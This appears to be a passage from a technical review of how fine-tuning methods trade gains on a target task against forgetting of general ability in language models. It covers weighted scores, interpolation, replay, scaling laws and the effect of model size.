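$$S_w=\Delta_g-w\,\Delta_d$$

The weight $w$ is the number of points of target gain the user would give up to avoid one point of general drop. The starting model always scores zero.

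| Method | $w=0.25$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12.1 | 2.6 | −22.9 |
| OFT, block 128 | 10.0 | 2.5 | −17.5 |
| OFT, block 32 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| VeRA | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Full fine-tuning gains 3.70 points more than block 32 and loses 10.14 more, so it ranks first when $w$ is below 3.70/10.14, or about 0.36. VeRA gains 7.50 points less than block 32 and does 2.98 better on general ability, so it ranks first when $w$ is above about 2.5. With the corrected rise of 0.28, that threshold is 2.6. Block 32 ranks first for values of $w$ in between.

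Block 128 is on the frontier, but no value of $w$ gives it the highest score. It scores higher than block 32 only if $w$ is below 0.11, and higher than full fine-tuning only if $w$ is above 1.04. On a plot, a straight line from block 32 to full fine-tuning passes 1.86 points of gain above block 128, and a run below such a line can never have the highest weighted score. Block 128 is still the best choice for someone who wants the largest gain with a drop of at most 10 points.

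A study that uses a weighted score can also report how much its conclusion depends on the weight. Shi and colleagues use $w=1$ with their clipped forgetting measure, and their replay method beats all seven competing methods in all six combinations of model and domain. They show that this holds for any weight above 0.31. Their method also dominates 35 of the 42 competing results, so the weight doesn't affect those comparisons. However, they chose the strength of their replay penalty by maximizing this same score on two of the six combinations, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tuned the other methods individually.

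### How strong is the evidence for orthogonal fine-tuning?

Huang and colleagues conclude that OFT often has the best frontier. The evidence is strongest for Qwen on mathematics, but even there it depends heavily on Natural Questions. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score on that benchmark from 26.4% to 2.1%, while OFT at block 32 lowered it by only 1.7 points. Full fine-tuning also lowered IFEval by 8.6 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 5.3. Without Natural Questions, full fine-tuning loses 7.0 points on average and block 32 loses 3.1. The weight $w$ at which block 32 overtakes full fine-tuning then rises from 0.36 to 0.96, so the two methods nearly tie at $w=1$.

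The Natural Questions scores also vary with LoRA rank in a way that is hard to explain as lost knowledge. After LoRA training on mathematics, Qwen scored 16.7% at rank 8, 3.8% at rank 16 and 13.8% at rank 32. The general tests used a context length of 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to reason at length might have reached the limit before answering.

Huang and colleagues also tested many of the models on six other benchmarks, including HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K. On these, block 32 averaged only 2.2 points higher than full fine-tuning, compared with 10.1 points higher on the main suite, and block 64 did slightly better than block 32.

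Huang and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate for each method. In SFT, they used $5\times10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning and $2\times10^{-4}$ for all ten other methods. That may be why PiSSA did so badly. Its mathematics score on Llama fell from 27.8% to 0.7%, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the shared rate was much too high for it. Lee and colleagues didn't test OFT or VeRA, so we can't tell from their results whether the rate suited those methods.

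Each result also comes from a single run. Block 32 learned more than block 16 and forgot less, despite having twice as many trainable parameters, so some of its lead may be luck. The evaluation seems to vary too, because the paper lists two general scores for the unchanged Llama model, 53.0 and 56.8. A difference of a few points in general score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

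The next table gives the target gain, then the general drop, for both models and both targets, calculated from the reported scores. The RL runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

| Method | Qwen, maths | Qwen, medicine | Llama, maths | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full | 15.3 / 12.7 | 7.3 / 12.6 | 6.1 / 13.2 | 2.8 / 27.0 |
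| SFT, OFT block 32 | 11.6 / 2.6 | 2.3 / 4.6 | 2.8 / 12.3 | −1.9 / 12.5 |
| SFT, LoRA rank 8 | 7.2 / 7.8 | 1.6 / 10.9 | −3.7 / 16.5 | −3.1 / 25.0 |
| SFT, VeRA | 4.1 / −0.3 | −17.9 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 6.2 | −0.8 / 4.1 |
| RL, full | 12.3 / −1.7 | −0.1 / 3.8 | 2.0 / 0.8 | 4.4 / 1.2 |
| RL, OFT block 32 | 12.6 / −1.9 | 0.4 / −0.3 | 2.2 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 0.7 |
| RL, LoRA rank 8 | 11.6 / −1.3 | 0.7 / 4.2 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 3.5 / −0.5 |

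On Llama, OFT's advantage in mathematics mostly disappears. Full fine-tuning gains 3.3 points more than OFT with block size 32 and loses 0.9 points more, so it has the better combined score if a point of loss is weighted less than about 3.7 times as heavily as a point of gain.

On Llama, SFT with LoRA lowered the mathematics score it was meant to raise at all four ranks, and it also lowered general ability by 15 to 17 points. The starting model is better than these runs on both measures, so a weighted score that compares only the runs would be choosing among models that fine-tuning made worse. Full fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama's mathematics score, and so did RL with LoRA, so neither the data nor LoRA alone can explain the decline, but an unsuitable learning rate could.

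The RL runs lost much less than most of the SFT runs. On Qwen mathematics, RL with block 32 dominates every SFT run except full fine-tuning, which is still better if $w$ is below 0.19. The choice between full fine-tuning, OFT and LoRA also mattered less with RL than with SFT. These runs also used fixed learning rates, and researchers dispute how much of the difference between SFT and RL would remain after careful tuning.

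### Equal gains, fixed budgets and areas

Runs with the same target gain can be compared on loss alone, without weighting one against the other. In the PEFT-Arena results, block 32 and a large version of another method, MiSS, both reached 46.93% on mathematics with Qwen. Block 32 lost 2.6 points of general ability and MiSS lost 14.2, so block 32 is better at that level of gain. The differences were much smaller at a lower gain, where smaller runs of three methods all reached 42.33%. OFT lost 4.4 points, LoRA lost 5.3, and DoRA, a LoRA variant that learns the size and direction of the change separately, lost 6.7.

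Two runs rarely match this closely, so researchers usually have to stop training at a chosen level of performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues trained small English models on Spanish text, aiming to stop each at the same Spanish loss, and compared how much English they had forgotten. But with a strong penalty on forgetting, small or heavily pretrained models still hadn't reached that loss after 100 passes through the data. A study should report such failures, because leaving them out would favour methods that learn too little.

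In a related experiment, Marek and colleagues express forgetting as lost pretraining. For example, a value of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts its original kind of text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. This is easier to interpret than a small rise in loss.

A developer can instead set a limit on forgetting and choose the run with the highest gain within it. Joshi and colleagues compared this rule with maximizing gain minus drop. The table shows the target gains for SFT and for SDFT, the self-distillation method.

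| Selection rule | Chemistry, SFT | Chemistry, SDFT | Bar exam, SFT | Bar exam, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of at most 2 points | 34.6 | 31.2 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Drop of at most 3 points | 35.6 | 36.0 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| Highest gain minus drop | 34.6 | 37.0 | 23.3 | 26.7 |

With a budget of 2 points, SFT leads by 3.4 points on chemistry. With a budget of 3, the methods are about level on chemistry, but SDFT's lead on the bar exam grows from 1.3 points to 11.2. One extra point of budget can change the outcome of the comparison, which is a problem when the measured drop is uncertain by about that much. Reporting results for several budgets would show whether the ranking depends on the budget chosen.

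All the methods in a comparison should also follow the same selection rule. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* includes a baseline that is SFT with a small learning rate, the largest that keeps average forgetting below 2 points. The training method is the same as in ordinary SFT, so any difference between the two comes from how the learning rate was chosen.

The area under a frontier summarizes a method across many budgets. For each budget $b$ up to a maximum $B$, take the best gain among runs whose drop is no larger than $b$, or zero if there are none, and then average:

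$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{\Delta_d\le b}\Delta_g\;db$$

The result is the average gain available to a user whose budget is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $B$. For the SFT runs on Qwen mathematics, it depends strongly on the maximum:

| Method | Runs | Budgets up to 15 points | Budgets up to 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | 4 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| LoRA | 4 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| VeRA | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
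| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 2.3 | 8.8 |

Full fine-tuning moves from last place to second when the maximum allowed loss doubles, because its only run loses 12.74 points and is excluded at lower limits. A few runs at lower learning rates would probably have raised its area.

An extra run can raise a method's area but never lower it, so methods should have equal numbers of runs. Joshi and colleagues point out that in their study SDFT had twice as many candidate runs as SFT, because it has one more setting to vary. They reduce the role of luck by choosing most settings on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

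### Tracing a curve with one penalty

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that changing only the strength of a KL penalty, $\beta$, can move a method from heavy forgetting to almost no learning. They added this penalty, which comes from the usual RL objective, to the ordinary SFT loss. They used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-following Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks such as simplifying text and generating headlines. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and the results are averages over seven runs.

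They also tried approximate replay, which mixes in ordinary web text instead of the pretraining data. The last two columns show the effect of adding one passage of web text per training example.

| $\beta$ | Gain | Drop | Gain with replay | Drop with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

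Without replay, the weakest KL penalty beats ordinary fine-tuning on both measures, gaining slightly more and losing 7 points less. Increasing the penalty from there reduces both gain and loss. Testing only $\beta=0.1$ might therefore suggest that KL penalties prevent learning, while testing only 0.001 might suggest that they leave most of the forgetting in place.

Replay improves most of the curve. At $\beta=0.001$, it reduces the drop by 5.6 points and the gain by 0.1 points. It also roughly doubles the computation, which a plot of gain against loss doesn't show. Varying the length of training as well would help show how much of the penalty's benefit early stopping could match, which matters because of trajectory lock-in.

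This study measures the drop in points of accuracy and the gain in points of BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. The models already averaged a BERTScore of about 81 before training, and no setting raised that average by more than about 3 points. Subtracting the drop from the gain ranks the $\beta=0.1$ run best among those without replay, even though it learned less than a third as much as ordinary fine-tuning. To weight the two scores sensibly, a user would first have to convert between their scales.

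### Final checkpoints that go too far

A developer can also trace a curve after training, by mixing the starting and final weights:

$$W(\alpha)=W_0+\alpha\,(W^*-W_0)$$

This is the starting model at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=1$. Every value in between gives another model to test without further training.

An intermediate model can be better than either end of the path if the gain comes early and the drop comes late. Suppose the model a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along has $2\alpha-\alpha^2$ of the final gain and $\alpha^2$ of the final drop. Halfway along, it has 75% of the gain and 25% of the drop. If full fine-tuning of Qwen on mathematics followed these curves, its halfway model would gain 11.5 points and lose 3.2, almost the same as OFT with block 32. Comparing only final checkpoints could therefore make a method seem more prone to forgetting than it is, because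 its final model has moved too far along the path.

Huang and colleagues found that SFT checkpoints consistently go past a point with a better balance of gain and loss. They adapted the interpolation formula for OFT because the points on a straight line between two rotations are generally not rotations. For example, if one rotation sends a vector to (1, 0) and another sends it to (0, 1), the average of the two shrinks the vector's length from 1 to about 0.71. OFT builds each rotation from a matrix $Q$, using $R=(I+Q)(I-Q)^{-1}$, so they multiplied $Q$ by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to get a smaller rotation.

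| $\alpha$ | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 0.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 1 (final model) | 46.9 | 44.4 |

At $\alpha=0.3$, the model keeps 90% of its mathematics gain, and its general score is higher than before fine-tuning. At $\alpha=0.7$, it scores higher than the final model on both measures. The mathematics score fluctuates by about two points near the end of the path, so the exact best value of $\alpha$ is uncertain.

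Huang and colleagues also tried the straight-line path for this model and got worse results. Those scores are odd, though, because they barely change between $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.9, and the mathematics score doesn't approach its value at either end of the path.

Huang and colleagues compared stopping training early with interpolating by plotting saved checkpoints alongside interpolated models. The two followed differently shaped curves, and the researchers concluded that early stopping could not reach the best trade-off. In their OFT models, the later layers had changed much more than the early ones, which suggested scaling down the changes in some layers more than in others. Scaling every layer's change down to match the least-changed layer also helped LoRA at rank 8, raising its mathematics score from 42.5 to 44.9 and its general score from 39.2 to 43.1.

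Overshoot can also occur in reinforcement learning. Between 200 and 500 steps of training with LoRA, Qwen's single-attempt mathematics score rose from 46.9% to 49.2%, but the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts fell from 76.7% to 73.8%. Applying only 30% of the weight change from the 500-step run brought that share back to 75.3% and raised general ability by 4.8 points.

A fair comparison should therefore allow every method to use interpolation and choose $\alpha$ on questions that don't count towards the final score. A fixed value, such as the $\alpha=0.5$ that *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* uses for its interpolation baseline, tests only one point on the path.

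### What a weight assumes about the user

A weighted score makes sense if the user has a mixture of requests and values every correct answer equally. Suppose a share $p$ of the requests concern the target task and the rest resemble the general-ability suite. The average change in accuracy is then

$$p\,\Delta_g-(1-p)\,\Delta_d$$

which ranks models in the same way as a weighted score with $w=(1-p)/p$. Equal weights correspond to a user who spends half their time on the target task. For the Qwen mathematics runs, full fine-tuning is best if more than 73% of requests are mathematical, VeRA is best if fewer than 28% are, and OFT with block 32 is best in between.

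This calculation assumes that the benchmarks resemble the user's requests. The contract company's model gained 25 points and lost 4.5, so it is better overall if at least 15% of requests concern contracts. But its largest loss was 14 points, on instruction following, which lawyers also need when they ask about contracts. If the contract test didn't require the model to follow detailed instructions, the 25-point gain overstates the improvement lawyers would see.

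The right weight also depends on how the company deploys the model. If the company can send contract questions to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the original, most of the general drop does the company no harm, and $w$ should be close to zero. If the fine-tuned model replaces the original for all staff, $w$ should be much higher.

A constant weight also counts every lost point equally and lets a large enough gain make up for any loss. Neither assumption suits a model that has to meet a minimum standard. Software that reads a model's output may still work when 1% of replies are in the wrong format but be unusable at 10%, and better contract drafting doesn't make up for answering dangerous requests. Such requirements work better as limits, with the weighted score used only to choose among the runs that meet them.

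## How much do fine-tuned models forget, and does size help?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to nearly everything a benchmark can measure. Counting item by item, Harmon and colleagues found that published models forgot between about 1% and 29% of questions, while another group of fine-tuned models lost 33 points on average. The training data, the starting model and the choice of tests all contribute to this spread. Model size also matters, although one early study of language models reported its effect in the wrong direction.

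### An early finding that larger models forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a row, starting with text simplification and ending with writing headlines under set constraints. The score of BLOOMZ-7.1B, the largest BLOOMZ model in the study, fell from 36.2% to 26.1% on the social science part of MMLU. Its overall MMLU score fell by 7.5 points, compared with 13.2 for LLaMA-7B, a raw pretrained model.

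They measured forgetting as the drop relative to the starting score, averaged over the five stages of training. By this measure, it roughly doubled between the smallest BLOOMZ model in the study and the largest:

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU before | MMLU after all five tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% | 23.8% | 9.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
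| 7.1 billion | 33.1% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and all four models ended within about a point of that. The smallest model started only 2 points above guessing, so its score could hardly drop by more than that, while the largest started 8 points above. Luo and colleagues suggest that the higher starting scores may explain the trend.

Their reading comprehension results are more informative because the models started further above the guessing rate, which is again 25% because each question has four options. Their measure of forgetting rises from 18% for the smallest model to 27% for the largest, but the order reverses if we count only the points above 25%. The smallest model fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, losing 81% of its advantage over guessing, while the largest fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, losing 66%.

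The starting model made a clearer difference. The same five tasks lowered the MMLU score by 13.2 points for LLaMA-7B but by 9.4 points for Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after general instruction tuning. Mixing 10,000 general instructions into LLaMA's training also reduced forgetting. Its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8% without these instructions, but to 30% with them.

### What published models lost at each stage

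Forgetting on five narrow writing tasks is a poor predictor of forgetting when developers try to build a useful model. Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of published models and training stages on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong (forgetting) and from wrong to right (backward transfer), both corrected for guessing. "Raw" means the starting model had no instruction tuning.

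| Training stage | Starting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Raw | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Raw | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Raw | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training, most models | Raw | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training, little data | Instruction-tuned | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
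| Reasoning training, much data, mixed subjects | Instruction-tuned | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Reasoning training, much data, code only | Instruction-tuned | 14.9–17.7% | 5.8–6.7% |

Harmon and colleagues describe most of these losses as low to moderate, well below what they expected from the continual-learning literature. In many cases the models gained more answers than they lost. The largest gains were in mathematics, where two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 newly solved about 35% of the questions. Much of this gain probably came from better elicitation, because raw models often perform at their full ability only with a carefully built prompt.

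Instruction tuning caused the heaviest losses in two groups of questions that the researchers call culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, forgot 25% of the culture questions. But the culture group contains only two tasks, on sports and movie recommendations, and the knowledge group includes a task about counting objects, so a loss in either group is weak evidence about a model's general knowledge of culture or the world.

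Narrow reasoning data caused more forgetting than mixed data. The researchers single out the models trained on code, although unreadable answers may inflate those models' forgetting figures. Two mathematics models did even worse, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgetting 21.4% of the questions and OpenMath2-8B forgetting 28.8%. The researchers group OpenMath2 with models trained from instruction-tuned models, but its forgetting ceilings are identical to those of the base Llama 3.1 8B, so they appear to have compared it with the base model.

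Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost answers by averaging a model's weights with those of its starting model. The same kind of interpolation improved the PEFT-Arena models, but here it helped only one of three models, and only slightly. One merged model repeated words and phrases, often without answering. The researchers suspect that large-scale training had moved the weights too far for a simple average to work.

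### Where a 33-point loss comes from

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested 19 fine-tuned models, 16 of them published models for mathematics or code, and reports an average loss of 33.2 points. Some of these models also appear in Harmon and colleagues' sample with the same starting models. For three of them, both papers give a result for the individual model:

| Model | Average change on Harmon and colleagues' benchmarks | Mathematics problems solved while obeying an extra rule |
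|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | +2.3 points | 31.9% → 17.6% |
| LIMO (32 billion) | +3.6 points | 31.9% → 22.9% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | +1.3 points | 17.4% → 13.6% |

(The middle column is backward transfer minus forgetting.) Both columns use the same training data and starting models, so the difference must come from the tests. These models got better at mathematics and slightly better at multiple-choice questions, but much worse at following a rule while solving a problem.

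Most of the suite behind the 33.2-point figure tests this kind of instruction-following. On IFEval, the mathematics models lost 18.6 points on average and the code models lost 29.9. The largest loss among the mathematics models, 40.4 points, was on a multilingual set of school problems. Its score depends only on whether the model introduces its answer with the word for "answer" in the right language, so a wrong solution can get full marks.

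The training data explains another part of the gap. The researchers trained three of the models themselves to estimate nutritional content, making ten passes through 40,000 English meal descriptions. When a description was in another language, the prompt asked for a reply in that language. The share of replies in the requested language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. The share of replies that recognized when a request had nothing to do with food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. Leaving out these two of the eleven results lowers the average from 33.2 points to 23.7.

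The starting model also matters. All 19 could already follow instructions, so they could lose that ability, whereas many of the starting models in Harmon and colleagues' sample had not been trained to follow instructions.

Some of the loss goes beyond format. The code models also fell from 86.1% to 62.5% on questions about English passages and from 95.9% to 62.2% on questions within a conversation. Another language model judged whether the answers were correct. One model with 14 billion parameters lost 73.4 points on the conversation test. The smaller losses are somewhat reassuring for a developer who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but the larger ones are closer to what a customer would notice in a chat.

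### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as the number of parameters or the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fits one to forgetting. The forgetting loss, $L_f$, measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the starting model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. It is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the starting model always spreads its probability over more than one token.

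Its relation to the loss on the fine-tuning data, $L_{ft}$, was close to a straight line:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

| Fine-tuning data | $c$ | $s$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca (instructions with answers from GPT models) | 1.73 | 2.05 | 0.945 |
| 100 recent news articles | 1.06 | 3.13 | 0.974 |

Lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 therefore raised the forgetting loss by about 0.17 on the instructions and 0.11 on the news. A second formula predicts forgetting from the number of trained parameters, $P$, and the number of training steps, $N$:

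$$L_f(P,N)=S-C\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

The other letters are fitted constants. On the instruction data, $\alpha$ is 0.035, $\beta$ is 0.147 and $\rho$ is 7.7. Training more parameters or taking more steps shrinks the bracketed term, so forgetting rises towards the limit $S$. This formula fits slightly better than the straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.960 on the instruction data and 0.977 on the news data.

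Kalajdzievski concludes that neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters can avoid forgetting, because both only move the model along the line. This is the same pattern as trajectory lock-in. But the evidence comes from one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, trained with LoRA at six ranks for 260 steps. The fit doesn't cover methods such as mixing in old data, which might shift the line. The straight line also tended to underestimate forgetting when applied to very different numbers of trained parameters and to other fine-tuning methods.

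The study also shows that a small drop in accuracy can hide larger changes in a model's behavior. After 200 steps on the instruction data, the model's score on ARC-Challenge fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as the starting model on just 67.2% of the questions. In a separate check of 50 harmful requests, the starting model refused 32. The version trained on news refused 24 and the version trained on instructions refused 16, even at the lowest LoRA rank.

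*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) covers full fine-tuning on one domain at a time, including the effect of mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Domains far from the pretraining data caused the most forgetting. The law's predictions have a mean relative error of 0.49%, but the relative error in the forgetting itself may be much larger. If the 0.49% is a share of the total loss, it is about 0.015 on a loss of 3, which is 15% of the forgetting when fine-tuning has raised the loss by only 0.1. The paper leaves LoRA for later work, so the two laws describe different training methods as well as different losses.

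### Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. The raw model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did about 3% worse on a test of instruction following and 2% worse on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as much text.

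The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. They had tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain it. But the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate fell over time, and the later ones might have differed for that reason. To rule this out, they pretrained small models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

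They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised the perplexity of longer-trained models more. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this growing sensitivity. Beyond a certain point, the sensitivity grew faster than the benefit, and the noisy models got worse with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern, and the turning point came earlier at higher learning rates.

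A simplified two-layer network shows how this can happen. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in a network of width $d$, the added damage is $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, so the net change in loss is

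$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage from the noise, so it is worthwhile. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15 in damage, so the network would do better after the noise if pretraining had stopped before learning that feature.

A lower fine-tuning learning rate can compensate for the extra sensitivity, but the model may then learn less of the target task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for the target task each time, the small models still eventually lost more general ability as pretraining got longer. This happened for four of the six tasks, including mathematics and code.

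OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no catastrophic overtraining when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't prove that larger models are immune, because the 1-billion-parameter model began to show it at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and 3 trillion tokens give the larger model only about 430.

### Spare capacity, replay and the learning rate

A model trained on a lot of text for its size may also have little room left for anything new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained two models of that size on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty on changes to their English predictions. The model pretrained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at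 English, while the one pretrained on more could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

This is evidence that limited capacity is a cause of forgetting, at least in very small models. Sensitivity to weight changes must matter too, because random noise did more damage to longer-trained models even though it contains nothing to learn. The two explanations may be related, since changing any of the weights does more damage to what a model has learned if the model uses its weights more fully.

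Replaying old data affected forgetting more than model size did. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of various sizes on educational web text, then fine-tuned them all on mathematics to the same loss. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on old text removed most of the forgetting at every size.

Replay can also use text the model generates itself. Given only the special token that marks the start of a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced text resembling its pretraining data. When researchers used this text for replay while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, it lost almost none of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Training the model to predict text from a different model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay, but penalizing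 changes to the trained model's predictions on that same text worked well.

Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate also reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Beyond that, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same Spanish loss and didn't reduce forgetting further. With replay, the models could train quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting, although a developer who downloads a finished model can't change that rate.

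### Does size help?

Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models at most stages, the opposite of Luo and colleagues' trend. The pattern is clearer when forgetting is divided by the share of answers that the starting model really knew:

| Training of Qwen2.5 models | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 13% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
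| Instruction tuning | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 27% | 19% | 13% | 12% |
| Reasoning training, little data (s1.1) | n/a | 12% | 7% | 5% |

Guessing may exaggerate the trend. Smaller models know fewer answers, so they guess more often, and the correction for guessing removes too little when they make a new guess each time. On four-option questions, this could account for about half of the difference in raw forgetting between the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models in the second row, but only about a fifth of the difference between the s1.1 models.

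The larger models may also have had less to learn. Harmon and colleagues did not compare models at equal gains on the target task, and a 32-billion-parameter model that already reasons well may need only small changes to imitate a teacher. Their comparison also cannot separate the effect of size from that of the number of pretraining tokens per parameter. If a developer pretrains every model in a family on the same text, the larger models see fewer tokens per parameter and should have more spare capacity.

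Marek and colleagues dealt with the first problem in their mathematics experiment by training every model to the same loss, and larger models still forgot less. But their models were tiny, with at most about 200 million parameters. No similarly controlled experiment in this report tests models of the size that companies deploy.

CapTrack shows that large models can still forget. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, and it lost 16.4% of its multilingual robustness. That model is more than twice as large as any in Harmon and colleagues' sample. Thede and colleagues also found that what a model can do and what it does by default drift in different patterns. The multiple-choice tests behind the table above reveal little about default behaviour, so size may protect a model's knowledge better than its default behaviour.

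The evidence favours larger models over smaller ones from the same family trained on the same data. Larger models start with higher scores, so they will probably keep a larger share of what they knew even if they lose as many points. But forgetting varies at least as much between training recipes. Among the 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from the same instruction-tuned Qwen, it ranged from 7.7% with a little reasoning data to 17.7% with a lot of code. For the contract company, choosing a model four times the size would reduce forgetting less than broadening the training data or adding replay, and it would make every question more expensive to answer.

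## Do LoRA and reinforcement learning forget less when the comparison is fair?

A developer can also try to reduce forgetting by changing the training method. Researchers have recommended LoRA over full fine-tuning and RL over SFT, and both cause less forgetting in many published comparisons. But these comparisons may overstate the advantage if the researchers didn't tune every method by the same rule, or if they compared forgetting without also comparing how much each method improved performance on the new task.

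The learning rate is usually the setting that matters most. When researchers retested some of the largest reported differences between SFT and RL with gentler settings for SFT, most of the difference disappeared. The evidence on LoRA is more mixed and varies by task.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

Much of LoRA's reputation for protecting a model's abilities comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on code or mathematics. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others made up to 16 passes through instruction data (questions with answers). They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. The general score is the average of three multiple-choice tests, mostly taken late in training.

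| Training data | Best target score, LoRA | Best target score, full | General score, LoRA | General score, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

(The LoRA figures are for rank 256, except the general score for code instructions, which is for rank 64.)

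On code, LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. With instruction data, it matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score and forgot less. With raw code, full fine-tuning reached higher scores but forgot more at any score LoRA could also reach.

Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on mathematics. It reached 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes through the instruction data, while LoRA took eight passes to reach 63.4%, and forgetting tended to grow with longer training. With raw mathematical text, the two methods' trade-off curves between learning and forgetting roughly overlapped at first, but full fine-tuning then reached much higher scores without forgetting more.

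LoRA also learned less and forgot less at lower ranks, so a developer can use the rank to trade learning against forgetting. On raw code, full fine-tuning made weight changes that LoRA could reproduce only with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual, which may be why LoRA fell behind there.

This comparison was fairer than most because Biderman and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. But they traced the trade-off curves by varying training length and rank, so the curves don't show how much full fine-tuning would have forgotten at a lower learning rate. They also recommend the highest learning rate at which LoRA trains stably, which makes sense for learning but could increase forgetting.

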